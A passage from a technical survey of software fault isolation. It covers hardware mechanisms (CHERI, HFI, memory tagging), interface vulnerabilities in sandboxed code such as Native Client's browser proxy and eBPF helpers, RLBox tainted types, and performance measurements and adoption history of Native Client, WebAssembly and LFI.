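| Is the address within the bounds? | 0x1010 is just past the last byte, 0x100F | Trap |

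The module can't forge a capability with wider bounds by writing it into memory as ordinary data, because any ordinary write clears the tag and an access through the result then fails the first check. Instructions that derive one capability from another can narrow the bounds and permissions but never widen them.

This is stricter than SFI, which would allow the read if both bytes were in the module's region. But a sandbox needs more than bounds on pointers. A compartment must start without any capability that leads to the host's data, directly or through other capabilities in memory. It also needs controlled ways in and out. For this, CHERI provides sealed capabilities, which a program can hold but not use or alter until it jumps to the approved entry point. Trusted code must clear leftover capabilities from the registers at each switch, and the memory allocator must keep old capabilities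 from reaching memory that now has another owner. The kernel must also limit what a compartment can request, for the same reason as with ERIM.

CHERI has no fixed limit on the number of compartments, and the host does not have to scan their code. But *Going beyond the Limits of SFI* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) points out that CHERI requires extensive changes to the processor, operating system and compiler, and that its larger pointers take up more memory and cache.

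In 2019 Brooks Davis and colleagues adapted the operating system FreeBSD and the database PostgreSQL to CHERI. On their experimental processor, setting up a database took about 7 percent more cycles. Arm later built a faster prototype, Morello. Robert Watson and colleagues estimated in 2023, from Morello's early results, that a mature design would lose about 2 to 3 percent of performance on standard integer benchmarks. Both figures are for memory safety, and frequent switches between compartments would add to them.

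Arm made Morello for research and did not sell it as a regular product. By 2025, chip designers could license a CHERI processor core from Codasip, and SCI Semiconductor had announced a CHERI microcontroller. Both are mainly for embedded devices, while memory protection keys are already in ordinary servers.

### A processor extension for sandboxes

Narayan and colleagues propose a smaller change, Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation (HFI). The host stores the bounds of a few memory regions in new registers and then switches the processor into sandbox mode. The processor compares each address with the bounds while translating the address, so the check adds no delay.

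For the regions meant for WebAssembly memories, HFI uses a single 32-bit comparison, whereas a general check would need two 64-bit comparisons, one for each end of the region. HFI's new load and store instruction always adds offsets to the region's first address, and it traps if an offset is negative or the sum overflows. The address therefore can't fall below the region, so the processor has to check only the upper end. Large regions must also start and end at multiples of 64 KiB, so the lowest 16 bits of an address don't affect the result.

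HFI has two modes. In native mode, untrusted machine code runs unmodified. The processor locks the region registers and turns every system call into a jump to the host's handler, so the host needs neither a code scanner nor ptrace. In hybrid mode, intended for WebAssembly, the code inside the sandbox may change regions and call the kernel directly. This is faster but safe only if the code came from a trusted compiler or passed a trusted verifier.

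No HFI processor was available for the tests, so Narayan and colleagues simulated one for short programs and used existing instructions to imitate its overhead for longer ones. The two methods gave running times within 8 percent of each other.

| Test | Existing method | HFI |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly on SPEC 2006 | Guard regions | 3.2% faster |
| Font rendering in Firefox | 1,823 ms with guard regions | 1,677 ms |
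| Enlarging a memory to 4 GiB in small steps | 10.92 s | 0.37 s |
| NGINX with protected keys | 1.9–5.3% slower with memory keys | 2.9–6.1% slower |
| Slowest requests with Spectre protection | 9–42% slower with Swivel | 0–2% slower |

The gain on SPEC is modest because guard regions already avoid most explicit checks. HFI has a clearer advantage in the number of sandboxes it allows. A WebAssembly memory with its guard region uses 8 GiB of address space, so a process with 128 TiB has room for 16,384. HFI doesn't need guard regions, and Narayan and colleagues could create 256,000 sandboxes of 1 GiB each.

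HFI also applies its bounds during speculative execution. But sandboxed code can still influence the processor's predictions for other programs, so a host needs further defences against Spectre.

### Using the hardware that exists

Two techniques from 2025, Segue and ColorGuard, improve WebAssembly on current processors. Segue keeps the starting address of the module's memory in the gs segment register, and the processor automatically adds it to each address the module uses. This frees a general-purpose register and often saves an instruction. Segue's developers, who again include Narayan and Garfinkel, report that it removed 44.7 percent of WebAssembly's overhead on a set of SPEC 2006 programs and 75 percent for font rendering in Firefox.

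ColorGuard uses protection keys to fit other modules into the empty guard regions. Neighbouring modules get different keys, and while a module runs, PKRU blocks its neighbours' keys. A stray access that would have hit unmapped memory now hits a neighbour's page and still traps. For example, 15 modules of up to 546 MiB each fit into the 8 GiB that one module used to need. ColorGuard does not need ERIM's scanner, since the WebAssembly compiler never produces WRPKRU for a module and the module cannot jump into the middle of an instruction. Both techniques reduce the sandbox's overhead, but the compiler stays in the trusted computing base.

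Hardware can limit the damage if the eBPF verifier accepts an unsafe program. SafeBPF, which Soo Yee Lim and colleagues presented in 2024, isolates eBPF programs from the rest of the kernel's memory. One version uses software guards, and the other uses Arm's memory tagging, which gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and traps an access if the pointer's tag doesn't match the memory's. Unlike CHERI's tag, the pointer's tag is part of an ordinary number that a program could compute, so trusted software must control which tags the program can use. SafeBPF slowed applications by at most 4 percent. MOAT, a related system, uses Intel's protection keys and reduced a packet filter's throughput by 3 percent.

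With such a barrier, Paul's faulty pointer of 2020 would have caused a trap when the program used it to access memory outside its own. The verifier is still needed to check that programs end and use kernel functions correctly.

### Repairing a chip or a checker

| Mechanism | What it confines | Added cost of a call and return | Sandboxes | Software still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIM | Reads and writes | 55–80 cycles | At most 16 | Kernel, scanner and trusted component |
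| CHERI | Reads, writes and jumps | Depends on the compartment design | No fixed limit | Kernel, allocator and switching code |
| HFI, native mode | Reads, writes, jumps and system calls | About 30–60 cycles for each protected entry or exit | No fixed limit | Kernel and runtime |
| LFI | Reads, writes and jumps | No switch of hardware protection | About 65,000 | Kernel, verifier and runtime |

CHERI and HFI's native mode remove code analysis from the trusted computing base, and HFI's comparison circuit is far simpler than the eBPF verifier's range tracking. But a mistake in a circuit is much harder to repair than one in software. Google could fix Native Client's 2008 validator bug, and later forbid the CLFLUSH instruction, by distributing a new validator. Manufacturers can correct some circuit errors with microcode, but others remain until the owner buys a new processor.

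Hardware features can also disappear, as happened to segment limits and to Intel's MPX, an extension for checking pointer bounds. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite overheads of up to 30 percent for sandboxes built on MPX, and Linux dropped support for it in 2020. A host that depends on such a feature then needs a replacement, while an SFI checker works on processors that were not designed for SFI.

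The case for hardware is strongest where the checker is large and changes often. A hardware barrier around eBPF programs would limit the damage from undiscovered verifier bugs, with an overhead of a few percent. LFI would gain less security from hardware because its verifier is small enough to test on every possible instruction. Neither kind of system removes the kernel interface, and the attacks on ERIM used that interface without needing a fault in the processor or in the scanner's search for WRPKRU.

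## What harm can confined code do through its interface?

In the attacks on ERIM, the kernel opened protected memory for code that could not open it itself. A host can damage its own memory in a similar way when it acts on what a sandbox returns. Suppose a browser runs an image decoder in a sandbox and expects a picture with 50 rows of 100 pixels. At four bytes per pixel, the picture takes 20,000 bytes, so the browser reserves a buffer of that size in its own memory. The decoder returns the number of bytes it produced, and the browser copies that many out of the sandbox.

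Suppose a malicious picture triggers a bug in the decoder, and the decoder returns 24,000. The browser then writes 4,000 bytes past the end of its buffer. The decoder never left its region, so a sound checker correctly admitted it. The faulty write is in the browser's own code, which the checker never examined.

Security researchers call the browser in this example a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own rights at the request of someone who lacks them. They call data from an untrusted source tainted until it has been checked.

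Checking the length is not enough if it lies in memory that the decoder can still change.

| Event | Length in shared memory |
|---|---|
| The browser checks that the length is at most 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Another thread in the sandbox changes the length | 24,000 |
| The browser reads the length again and copies that many bytes | 24,000 |

Programmers call this a double fetch. To avoid it, the browser has to copy the length into its own memory, then check and use only the copy.

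*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in the image program ImageMagick. A research system had moved ImageMagick's Ghostscript library, which has a history of serious bugs, into a separate process. But ImageMagick gives the library a function to call when delivering messages. The function copied each message to whatever address the library supplied, so the library could make ImageMagick overwrite its own memory.

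### Native Client's requests to the browser

To draw graphics, play sound or read files, Native Client modules sent requests to the browser, where a proxy unpacked each request and passed it on. In his 2012 analysis, *Google Native Client*, Rohlf reports that he reviewed this proxy for Google in June 2011 and found ten vulnerabilities in three weeks, none of them in the validator.

One bug was in the code that created images. The browser multiplied the width by the height and rejected the image if the product did not fit in a signed 32-bit number. It later multiplied the product by four, because each pixel takes four bytes, but did not check the result. An image of 32,768 by 32,769 pixels passes the check but needs 4,295,098,368 bytes. In 32 bits this number wraps around to 131,072, so the browser would reserve far too little memory.

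Other functions copied data without checking that it fit in the buffer. In the audio code, the browser could use a communication channel after the module had closed it. The file path check required only that a path start with a slash and contain valid text, so a path could still use ".." to reach another directory.

Rohlf considered these interfaces arguably easier to attack than the inner sandbox, because there were many of them and each release added more. He thought the 32-bit x86 sandbox had held up well but was less sure of the newer versions. The 64-bit version had let modules escape through BSF, an instruction that does not always write to its destination register.

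An attack at Google's 2012 Pwnium contest went through the graphics interface. Chromium Blog's *Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) explains how the contestant Pinkie Pie combined six bugs, none of them in the validator. The first bug let an ordinary web page run a Native Client module, which Chrome was then supposed to allow only for installed apps and extensions. The module could send low-level commands to Chrome's graphics process, which had more privileges than it did.

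The second bug was in how that process calculated how many results would fit in a buffer. It subtracted four bytes from the buffer's size without checking that the size was at least four. With a smaller buffer, the unsigned result wrapped around to a huge number. A later calculation also overflowed, and the graphics process wrote eight bytes past the end of the buffer. This was enough for Pinkie Pie to take control of the process. He used the remaining bugs to impersonate Chrome's extension manager and install a plug-in that ran outside the sandbox.

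Google blocked the attack within 24 hours. Rohlf points out that Native Client had made the attack easier. Without a module, an attacker would have had to take over the code that displays web pages before sending those commands.

### Kernel functions the verifier does not read

eBPF programs have a similar interface in the kernel functions they may call, known as helpers, whose own code the verifier does not check. Two years before they published Rex, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, argued that helpers undermine the verifier's guarantees even if the verifier itself has no bugs.

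Linux 5.18 had 249 eBPF helper functions, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. Some are tiny, but about a third can end up calling 500 or more other kernel functions. Developers often add a helper because the verifier would reject the same operation in an eBPF program, so the verifier's false rejections increase the amount of code that it doesn't check.

Jia and colleagues demonstrated two failures. In one, a helper accepted a structure that contained a pointer. The verifier checked the structure but not the pointer inside it, so a null pointer crashed the kernel. Further analysis showed that an attacker could also use the bug to read kernel memory.

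The other program put one loop inside another with the helper `bpf_loop`. It ran for 800 seconds while holding a kernel lock, and the researchers calculated that a larger version could run for millions of years. The verifier's guarantee that the program would end was correct, but the kernel also needs it to end soon.

They also counted the security-related bugs that developers had fixed in 2021 and 2022.

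| Kind of bug | In helpers | In the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary or out-of-bounds access | 2 | 8 |
| Leak of a kernel pointer | 0 | 5 |
| Use of a null pointer | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 22 |

The totals are similar, but the verifier's bugs more often exposed memory, while a null pointer usually just causes a crash. On these figures, helpers are a second source of risk but don't make the verifier's bugs less important. Helpers can also connect programs that the verifier has checked only separately. *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting* (Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, 2024) reports that such combinations can break the verifier's guarantees, for example about how much kernel stack the programs use.

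Kernel developers have since taken steps that partly address the criticism, although they had other reasons too. *Modernize BPF*, a 2024 slide deck from bpfconf, lists a hash table and text functions written as BPF programs, which the verifier can check like any other. It also proposes locks that detect deadlocks at run time, as a further defence against bugs in the verifier and the code around it.

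In *kfuncs inlining*, Zingerman (2025) proposes compiling some kernel functions to BPF and inserting them into the programs that call them. His main example is a speedup, in which one small test ran 1.53 times as fast, but he also discusses verifying the functions' code. Verification would not work for every helper, since many exist because the verifier cannot analyze what they do. Rex does not avoid the problem either, because its Rust library still calls the kernel's existing functions.

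### Errors that stay inside a module

A WebAssembly module from an honest producer can also cause harm if its code has a bug. In 2020 Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel studied what happens when C programs with memory errors run as WebAssembly. The engine protects return addresses, but the module can write anywhere in the single block of memory that holds a C program's arrays, text and other data. Ordinary machine code usually has constants in read-only memory and often has extra checks against overflows on the stack, but the compilers they studied provided neither for WebAssembly.

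In one demonstration, a web page converted pictures using a module that contained an old version of the image library libpng with a known overflow. A malicious picture overwrote HTML elsewhere in the module's memory, and the module returned the altered HTML to the page as part of its output. The browser then ran the attacker's script with the rights of the website. In another demonstration, an overflow changed a file name that the programmer had declared constant, so the program wrote to a different file.

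In both cases, the module accessed only its own memory, so neither attack broke the sandbox. If the host trusts a module's output because the module's producer is reputable, compiling old C code to WebAssembly can make some attacks easier.

### RLBox and tainted types

*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes sandboxing Firefox's media libraries. Firefox's programmers had written the surrounding code assuming the libraries were trustworthy, so the researchers had to add the missing checks on tainted data. They made numerous mistakes in doing so, and found many of them only after building a tool to help.

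That tool, RLBox, is a C++ library that uses the compiler to find missing checks. It gives a value from the sandbox a special type, such as `tainted<int>` instead of `int`. Both types look the same in memory, so the label adds no overhead at run time. But the compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value where the program needs an ordinary one. A simplified version of the browser's code for the decoder example would work like this.

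| Code in the browser | Result |
|---|---|
| `n = sandbox_invoke(decode)` | n has the type `tainted<int>` |
| `m = n + 16` | Allowed, and m is tainted too |
| `if (n > 0)` | Compiler error |
| `memcpy(buffer, pixels, n)` | Compiler error |
| `size = n.verify(check)` | Runs the programmer's check and returns an ordinary `int` |

The programmer writes the function `check`, called a validator. Here it should return the length if the length is between 0 and 20,000, and otherwise abandon the picture. If the decoder returns 24,000, the browser abandons the picture before making the copy.

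RLBox automatically checks that any pointer the browser receives from the sandbox points into the sandbox's memory, and it marks anything the browser reads through that pointer as tainted. Code that would pass the sandbox a pointer to the browser's memory does not compile, because the pointer could reveal where the browser keeps its data.

The programmer must check values in shared memory with `copyAndVerify`, which copies each value before checking it. The compiler reports an error if the programmer uses `verify` instead. If several parts of the browser need the same shared value, the programmer can freeze it. RLBox then keeps a copy in the browser's memory and confirms at each use that the original has not changed.

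A library may also call the browser at the wrong time. When libjpeg, the library that decodes JPEG pictures, finds an error, it calls a function that returns the browser to a point the browser saved earlier. If libjpeg calls this function before the browser has saved one, the browser may jump to an address that the attacker chose. RLBox lets the library call only those browser functions that the browser has registered. The browser can withdraw a function when the library should no longer call it, but RLBox cannot work out by itself when that is.

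Adapting Firefox to a sandboxed library took a little over two days and about 180 lines of code on average. For six libraries, the compiler flagged 100 places that needed a check, and 35 different validators covered them. The validators averaged two to four lines each, but Narayan and colleagues found them the hardest part of the adaptation because the programmer has to understand what each value means.

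With all six libraries in SFI sandboxes, web pages took 3 percent longer to load, and Firefox's peak memory use rose by 25 percent. RLBox's own checks added less than 1 percent to image decoding time. Mozilla first released RLBox to ordinary users in 2020, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac, using WebAssembly to confine the font library Graphite. In Firefox 95, Mozilla extended RLBox to other libraries, including the spelling checker Hunspell.

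### When the validator is wrong

RLBox requires the programmer to write a check, but it cannot verify that the check is correct. Narayan and colleagues assume that it is. In the decoder example, a validator that tests only whether the length is at most 20,000 would accept −1. C++'s copying function treats lengths as unsigned numbers, so −1 would become the largest possible length and the function would write far past the buffer.

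A programmer also has to decide which rule to check. Firefox's JPEG code multiplies the current row number by the width to find where in its buffer a row belongs. A validator could test whether a whole row fits at that position, or whether the row number is at most the picture's height, a limit guaranteed in libjpeg's documentation.

The second validator relies more on the rest of Firefox. For a picture with 50 rows, numbered 0 to 49, the documentation allows a row number of 50 to signal that the decoder has finished. A row at that position would start just past the end of the buffer, and Firefox is safe only because its loop stops before it gets to that row.

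The function `unsafeUnverified` removes the taint without any check. Programmers use it temporarily while they are adapting the code. It is also useful for pixels, since any combination of bytes is a valid picture and copying every image would take time. But the program still compiles if someone forgets to replace a temporary use.

### Testing interfaces with altered values

Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how many interface bugs a programmer would face when splitting an existing program into isolated parts. Their tool, ConfFuzz, runs the unsplit program and alters data as it crosses a possible boundary. It might replace a length with the largest possible number, change a pointer to an unmapped address, or swap two objects of different types. A memory-error detector then reports whether the other side fails.

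They applied it to 25 programs and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. In most of these, the library was the untrusted part. In the other eight, the library or function held something valuable, such as encryption keys, and the rest of the program was untrusted.

| | Untrusted library | Untrusted program |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 31 | 8 |
| Different bugs | 379 | 250 |
| Bugs with a faulty write | 124 | 60 |
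| Faulty writes whose address the attacker could vary | 105 | 17 |

The 629 bugs came from 15,371 crashes. One of the bugs was a roughly ten-year-old flaw in the login code of sudo, a tool for running commands as administrator. The researchers also showed that an attacker could extract keys from OpenSSL even after a programmer had isolated the keys.

ConfFuzz found these 629 bugs in programs that nobody had adapted for isolation. The counts show what can go wrong if someone adds isolation but leaves the interface unchanged, and they don't measure the bugs in finished sandboxes. The tested programs could contain more bugs, because ConfFuzz did not look for double fetches or leaks, and some tests reached only a small part of an interface.

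Lefeuvre and colleagues found that the complexity of the objects passed across an interface mattered more than the number of functions in it, which did not predict the number of bugs. An Apache module with a single function had 71 bugs, while a part of the libxml2 library had none, even though the test called all 47 of its functions. The complicated kernel objects that some eBPF helpers handle may therefore be more worrying than the growing number of helpers.

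Fixing many of the bugs also took more than an extra check. If two sides share a lock, for example, the untrusted side can corrupt it at any time, so the programmer has to redesign how the two sides work together. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no system that prevented every kind of interface bug they identified. They considered RLBox the most comprehensive, but objected that it depends heavily on handwritten checks.

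### WaVe's verified runtime

A WebAssembly runtime handles fewer kinds of request than a browser with dozens of libraries, so a proof is more practical. In 2023 Evan Johnson, who had led the work on VeriWasm, and his colleagues presented WaVe, a runtime that implements WASI. WASI is a standard set of calls that modules use to access files and the network.

Suppose a module has 1,048,576 bytes of memory and calls the runtime to read 4,096 bytes from a file into that memory at position 1,048,000. The data would extend 3,520 bytes past the end of the module's memory. If the runtime passes the request to the kernel unchecked, the kernel could overwrite the host's data, because it does not enforce the module's limits. The compiler's bounds checks would not prevent this, because the kernel writes the data, not the module's compiled code.

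WaVe is written in Rust, and its developers used Prusti, an automatic verifier for Rust programs, to prove that the runtime never makes such a call and that it gives a module access to files and the network only as the host's policy allows. The proof assumes that Prusti, the Rust compiler and the developers' description of what each system call does are correct. In their tests, WaVe was about as fast as established runtimes.

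Such a proof addresses a real weakness, since Wasmtime had bugs in 2026 in file access and in passing text between modules. But the proof covers only the runtime. If another program later reads a file that the module was allowed to write, that program has to check the contents itself.

### Answers that pass every check

Even a perfect validator may be unable to detect a wrong answer. In the decoder example, a length of 12,000 bytes is in bounds even if the picture needs 20,000. If the browser displays the whole buffer, the last 8,000 bytes show whatever was in that memory before. The browser can prevent this by requiring exactly 20,000 bytes, but it still cannot tell whether the pixels match the original picture.

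A compromised image decoder that returns the wrong image usually does little harm. But Firefox also uses zlib to decompress web pages, which may contain scripts. A compromised zlib could return a different script of a plausible length, and the browser would run it with the website's rights. The script may pass every check that RLBox can make.

Narayan and colleagues therefore limited how far incorrect output could spread. Their version of Firefox uses separate sandboxes for different libraries, websites and types of content, so a malicious audio file cannot alter the scripts that zlib decompresses, and one site's data cannot affect another's. Within a single site, the browser still has to trust zlib's output.

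A host can sometimes protect itself better by checking a module's answer instead of its code. It can confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains the original items, or compare a decompressed file with a checksum from a trusted source. But if a confined module reports only whether a digital signature is valid, "yes" and "no" are both acceptable values, and the host can't tell from the answer alone whether it is correct. Memory confinement limits where the module can write but doesn't make its answer correct, so the host has to verify the signature itself or trust the module.

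## How much speed does checking cost, and did it decide adoption?

Checked code can be slower than ordinary code for four reasons. The host has to check the code before it runs, the code may contain extra instructions such as masks, the compiler may have to give up useful optimisations, and every call between a module and its host takes time.

| | Check at load time | Extra instructions | Lost optimisations | Calls to the host |
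|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client | Fast pass over the machine code | Masks and padding | No ordinary return instruction | Through trampolines |
| LFI | Fast pass over the machine code | Guards, and padding on x86 | Fewer registers for the program | Through a table of runtime addresses |
| WebAssembly | Type check, usually followed by compilation | Type checks on some calls, and sometimes bounds checks | Little use of processor-specific instructions | Through the engine |
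| eBPF | Path-by-path analysis, usually followed by compilation | Few, mostly against Spectre | Programmers rearrange code to pass | Ordinary function calls |

eBPF moves most of its cost to load time. The verifier may have to process a million instructions, but it does so only once, however many packets the program later handles.

The other checks are quick. On a MacBook Air, Yedidia found that LFI's verifier checked about 34 MB of machine code per second. It checked each program he used from SPEC 2017, a standard set of demanding programs such as compilers and video encoders, in less than 0.3 seconds. A WebAssembly validator checked 3 MB per second on the same laptop, and an engine still has to compile the module afterwards.

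### When a sandbox is faster than a process

Code in a separate process runs at full speed, but each exchange with the host is slow. In Yedidia's test on an Apple M1 processor, passing a byte between two LFI sandboxes took 46 nanoseconds, while passing it between two Linux processes took 1,504. On the same processor, LFI's guards slowed code by 6.4 percent, or 64 nanoseconds for every microsecond of work.

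If each request to a library has the same overhead as in that test, the process adds 1,458 nanoseconds more per request than LFI does. LFI's guards add that much time over about 23 microseconds of work, so LFI is faster only for requests shorter than that.

Android runs its media codecs, which compress and decompress sound and video, in a separate process. According to Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, communicating with that process adds roughly 50 percent to audio encoding time. In their test on a Pixel 9 phone, LFI slowed audio decoding by about 11 percent. The comparison is only rough because encoding and decoding are different jobs.

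Android 16 introduced the option of running codecs inside the app's own process, which also avoids communication between processes. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025) explains that this saves power but makes security exploits easier. The overhead of a sandbox can thus determine whether anyone isolates a library.

### Thirty years of measurements

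Most researchers use the SPEC benchmarks, which compute a lot and rarely call their host, to measure how much extra instructions and lost optimisations slow programs down. In 2019 Abhinav Jangda and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used SPEC to compare WebAssembly in two browsers with native code. Their figures are now out of date because both browsers' compilers have since changed. Yedidia's 2024 tests are a newer comparison, but he is also LFI's main developer.

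| System | Year | Benchmark | Processor | Guards | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFI | 1993 | SPEC 92 | MIPS and Alpha | Loads, stores, jumps | About 20% |
| PittSFIeld, in Google's test | By 2010 | Not named | 32-bit x86 | Stores, jumps | About 25% |
| Native Client | 2009 | SPEC 2000 | 32-bit x86 | Jumps (segments confine memory accesses) | About 5% |
| Native Client | 2010 | SPEC 2000, integer programs | Intel Core 2 Quad, 64-bit | Stores, jumps | 7% |
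| Native Client | 2010 | SPEC 2000, integer programs | ARM Cortex-A9 | Stores, jumps | 5% |
| WebAssembly in Firefox | 2019 | SPEC 2006 and 2017 | 64-bit x86 | Loads, stores, jumps | 45% |
| WebAssembly in Chrome | 2019 | SPEC 2006 and 2017 | 64-bit x86 | Loads, stores, jumps | 55% |
| WebAssembly in Wasmtime | 2024 | Seven SPEC 2017 programs | Apple M1 | Loads, stores, jumps | 67% |
| WebAssembly in WAMR | 2024 | Seven SPEC 2017 programs | Apple M1 | Loads, stores, jumps | 18% |
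| LFI | 2024 | SPEC 2017 | Apple M1 | Loads, stores, jumps | 6% |

The figure for 1993 comes from Yedidia's later summary, and those for PittSFIeld and the first Native Client come from Sehr and colleagues.

The rows are not directly comparable because they use different programs, processors and compilers, and some of the sandboxes let a module read its host's memory. LFI's developers measured how much overhead each kind of guard adds on three newer processors. The results for Intel and AMD are from Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) Target for x86-64*.

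| LFI guards | Apple M2 | Intel i7-13700K | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Jumps and stores | 1.6% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Jumps, stores and loads | 6.9% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

Guarding loads accounts for most of the slowdown on the Apple processor. Native Client's 5 percent slowdown on ARM is therefore not better than LFI's 6 percent, since only LFI's figure includes guarding loads.

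The measured slowdown also depends on which native version of a program is used for comparison. One SPEC 2000 program, mcf, took 105 seconds as ordinary 64-bit code and 60.3 seconds under Native Client. It ran faster because Native Client used 32-bit pointers, which take half the memory of 64-bit pointers, so more of the program's data fit in the processor's cache. Compiled as ordinary 32-bit code, mcf took 59.5 seconds. When Sehr and colleagues compared Native Client with the faster native version of each program, its average slowdown was 15 percent instead of 7 percent.

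The slowdown also varied widely between programs. The database program vortex ran 43 percent slower under 64-bit Native Client than as 64-bit native code, and Sehr and colleagues warned that "nobody should expect to get 'average' performance". On a cheaper Intel Atom processor, which cannot reorder instructions to hide the extra work, the average slowdown for six of the programs was 18.5 percent.

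### Where the time goes

Padding causes a large part of the slowdown on x86. Native Client's bundles increased the size of 64-bit x86 programs by 62 percent on average, according to Yedidia, so less of each program fit in the processor's instruction cache. On ARM, whose bundles are smaller, programs grew by about 20 percent. LFI still needs bundles on x86, but it pads them by adding unused prefix bytes to existing instructions. The processor can discard these bytes early, whereas it has to handle each do-nothing instruction separately. This lowers the overhead by one to two percentage points.

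Masking slows a program less if it can share an instruction with other work. LFI's basic guard takes two processor cycles on ARM64. For a simple load, LFI can instead use a form of the load instruction that adds the lower half of the address to the sandbox's start and takes no longer than an ordinary load. If a program stores four numbers at offsets of 8, 16, 24 and 32 bytes from one address, LFI guards that address once and uses the result for all four stores. Sharing guards reduces the overhead by about 1.5 percentage points.

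Reserving registers leaves fewer for the program, but Yedidia found little effect from reserving five of ARM64's 31. Forbidding an ordinary instruction can slow a program more. Native Client replaced each x86 return with a masked jump, which the processor predicts less well. In the chess program crafty, wrongly predicted branches rose from 2 to 8 percent.

Every engine in the 2024 tests used guard regions instead of bounds checks, so bounds checks did not cause WebAssembly's slowdown. Yedidia modified wasm2c, a tool that translates WebAssembly into C, to find some of the causes.

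| Version of wasm2c | Slowdown on Apple M1 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 37.5% |
| Without the barrier that preserves traps | 20.8% |
| Also with the memory's start kept in a register | 15.7% |

The WebAssembly standard requires a program to stop if it reads outside its memory, even if it never uses the value. An optimising C compiler would delete a read whose value is unused, so wasm2c inserts a barrier to prevent this. Without the barrier, the compiled program runs faster but no longer follows the standard. The engine WAMR leaves the barrier out by default. LFI allows the compiler to delete unused reads because removing them cannot harm the host.

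Yedidia suggests two further causes. Calls through a table require a type check, and the extra stage of translation makes it harder for the compiler to combine functions or use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wasmtime was slower than the others partly because its compiler, Cranelift, optimises less than LLVM.

### Why Google gave up Native Client

Browsers adopted WebAssembly even though Native Client was faster, so speed does not seem to have decided the choice. Native Client ran most programs close to native speed, while programs in WebAssembly still took about 50% longer than native code in 2019. But in May 2017 Google announced that it would withdraw PNaCl, the portable version of Native Client, in early 2018, except for Chrome's own apps and extensions.

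Nelson (2017), in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!*, gives Google's reasons for replacing PNaCl with WebAssembly. PNaCl worked well in Chrome but did not give developers a solution that worked in all browsers. Other browser makers had united behind WebAssembly, and few people used PNaCl.

Portability between processors was part of the problem at first. A Native Client module contained machine code for one type of processor, so developers had to compile a separate version for each. PNaCl solved this in 2013 by letting them distribute a single file that Chrome translated on the user's computer. Google withdrew PNaCl anyway, so the lack of support in other browsers was probably the bigger obstacle.

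To support Native Client, another browser would have needed both the validator and Pepper, the interface through which modules sent requests to the browser. Only Chrome supported all of Pepper, and Mozilla declined to adopt it. Tom's Hardware's *Chrome To Deprecate ‘PNaCl,’ Embrace New ‘WebAssembly’ Standard* recounts that Google had made PNaCl open source, but Mozilla created its own alternative, asm.js. A compiler can produce asm.js from C, and because it is a restricted form of JavaScript, every browser could already run it, though not always quickly.

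WebAssembly kept this advantage because its modules use the interfaces that browsers already offer to JavaScript. By October 2017 all major browsers supported it, according to Slashdot's *All Major Browsers Now Support WebAssembly*.

Native Client's small checker also improved security less in browsers than it might have in other hosts. Every browser already trusted a large JIT compiler to run JavaScript from any website, and an attacker could look for bugs there even if Native Client had none. WebAssembly could use much of the same compiler, so it added less new code that the browser had to trust. This argument is weaker for a cloud server that does not run JavaScript, since its owner could do without a trusted compiler.

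Speed was still a minimum requirement. Nelson mentions a video editor and games that ran well in WebAssembly, so it was fast enough for the programs Google cared about. Outside the browser, Yedidia gives other reasons developers moved away from SFI, including code size, the irregular x86 instruction set and the work of maintaining modified compilers. Native Client also never ran more than one sandbox in a process, while cloud companies needed thousands.

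### Checkers in use in 2026

Every major browser includes a WebAssembly validator, as do the servers of Fastly and Cloudflare, which run customers' code close to end users. The eBPF verifier is part of Linux, and Microsoft's eBPF for Windows uses the PREVAIL verifier.

Firefox also uses WebAssembly to contain bugs in libraries that Mozilla compiles itself. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six of these libraries: two for fonts, two for audio, the spelling checker Hunspell and the XML parser Expat. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, translates the result to C with wasm2c, and compiles that into the browser. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains that running such small components in separate processes would have used too much memory and forced programmers to rewrite the surrounding code to wait for replies.

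No WebAssembly file reaches the user, and Firefox does not check these libraries when it starts. It relies on Mozilla's compilers to have inserted the right guards. This is reasonable because the libraries' authors are not trying to attack Firefox, but it means a widely used form of software fault isolation has no checker on the user's machine.

The list contains no image decoders, although the research version of Firefox had sandboxed them. Speed may be one reason. LFI's developers, some of whom worked on sandboxing in Firefox, say that WebAssembly's limited vector instructions and lack of support for hand-written assembly make it impractical for fast media codecs. They report that the Firefox team is looking into LFI for this reason.

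LFI is closer to production than it was in 2024. LLVM's developers added its ARM64 target in December 2025, as Yedidia (2025), in *[LFI] Introduce AArch64 LFI Target*, records, and the LLVM 22.1.0 documentation describes it. LLVM Weekly (2026) reported in July that they had also added 64-bit x86 support. LFI's developers say that Android teams already use LFI, Google Cloud is preparing to use it, and ChromeOS will follow once the x86 version is available.

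Android 17's source code includes the LFI runtime (Android, *LFI Runtime*) and an integration with RLBox (Android, *RLBox LFI Sandbox Integration*), but this does not show that phones already run any particular library in an LFI sandbox.

LFI may also be extended to the Linux kernel, where device drivers normally run with full privileges. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes an experimental system that checks drivers' machine code, then loads them into sandboxes inside the kernel. Instead of kernel pointers, the system gives drivers numbers that they cannot use as addresses. The prototype handles only simple computational modules, not yet drivers for real devices such as network cards.

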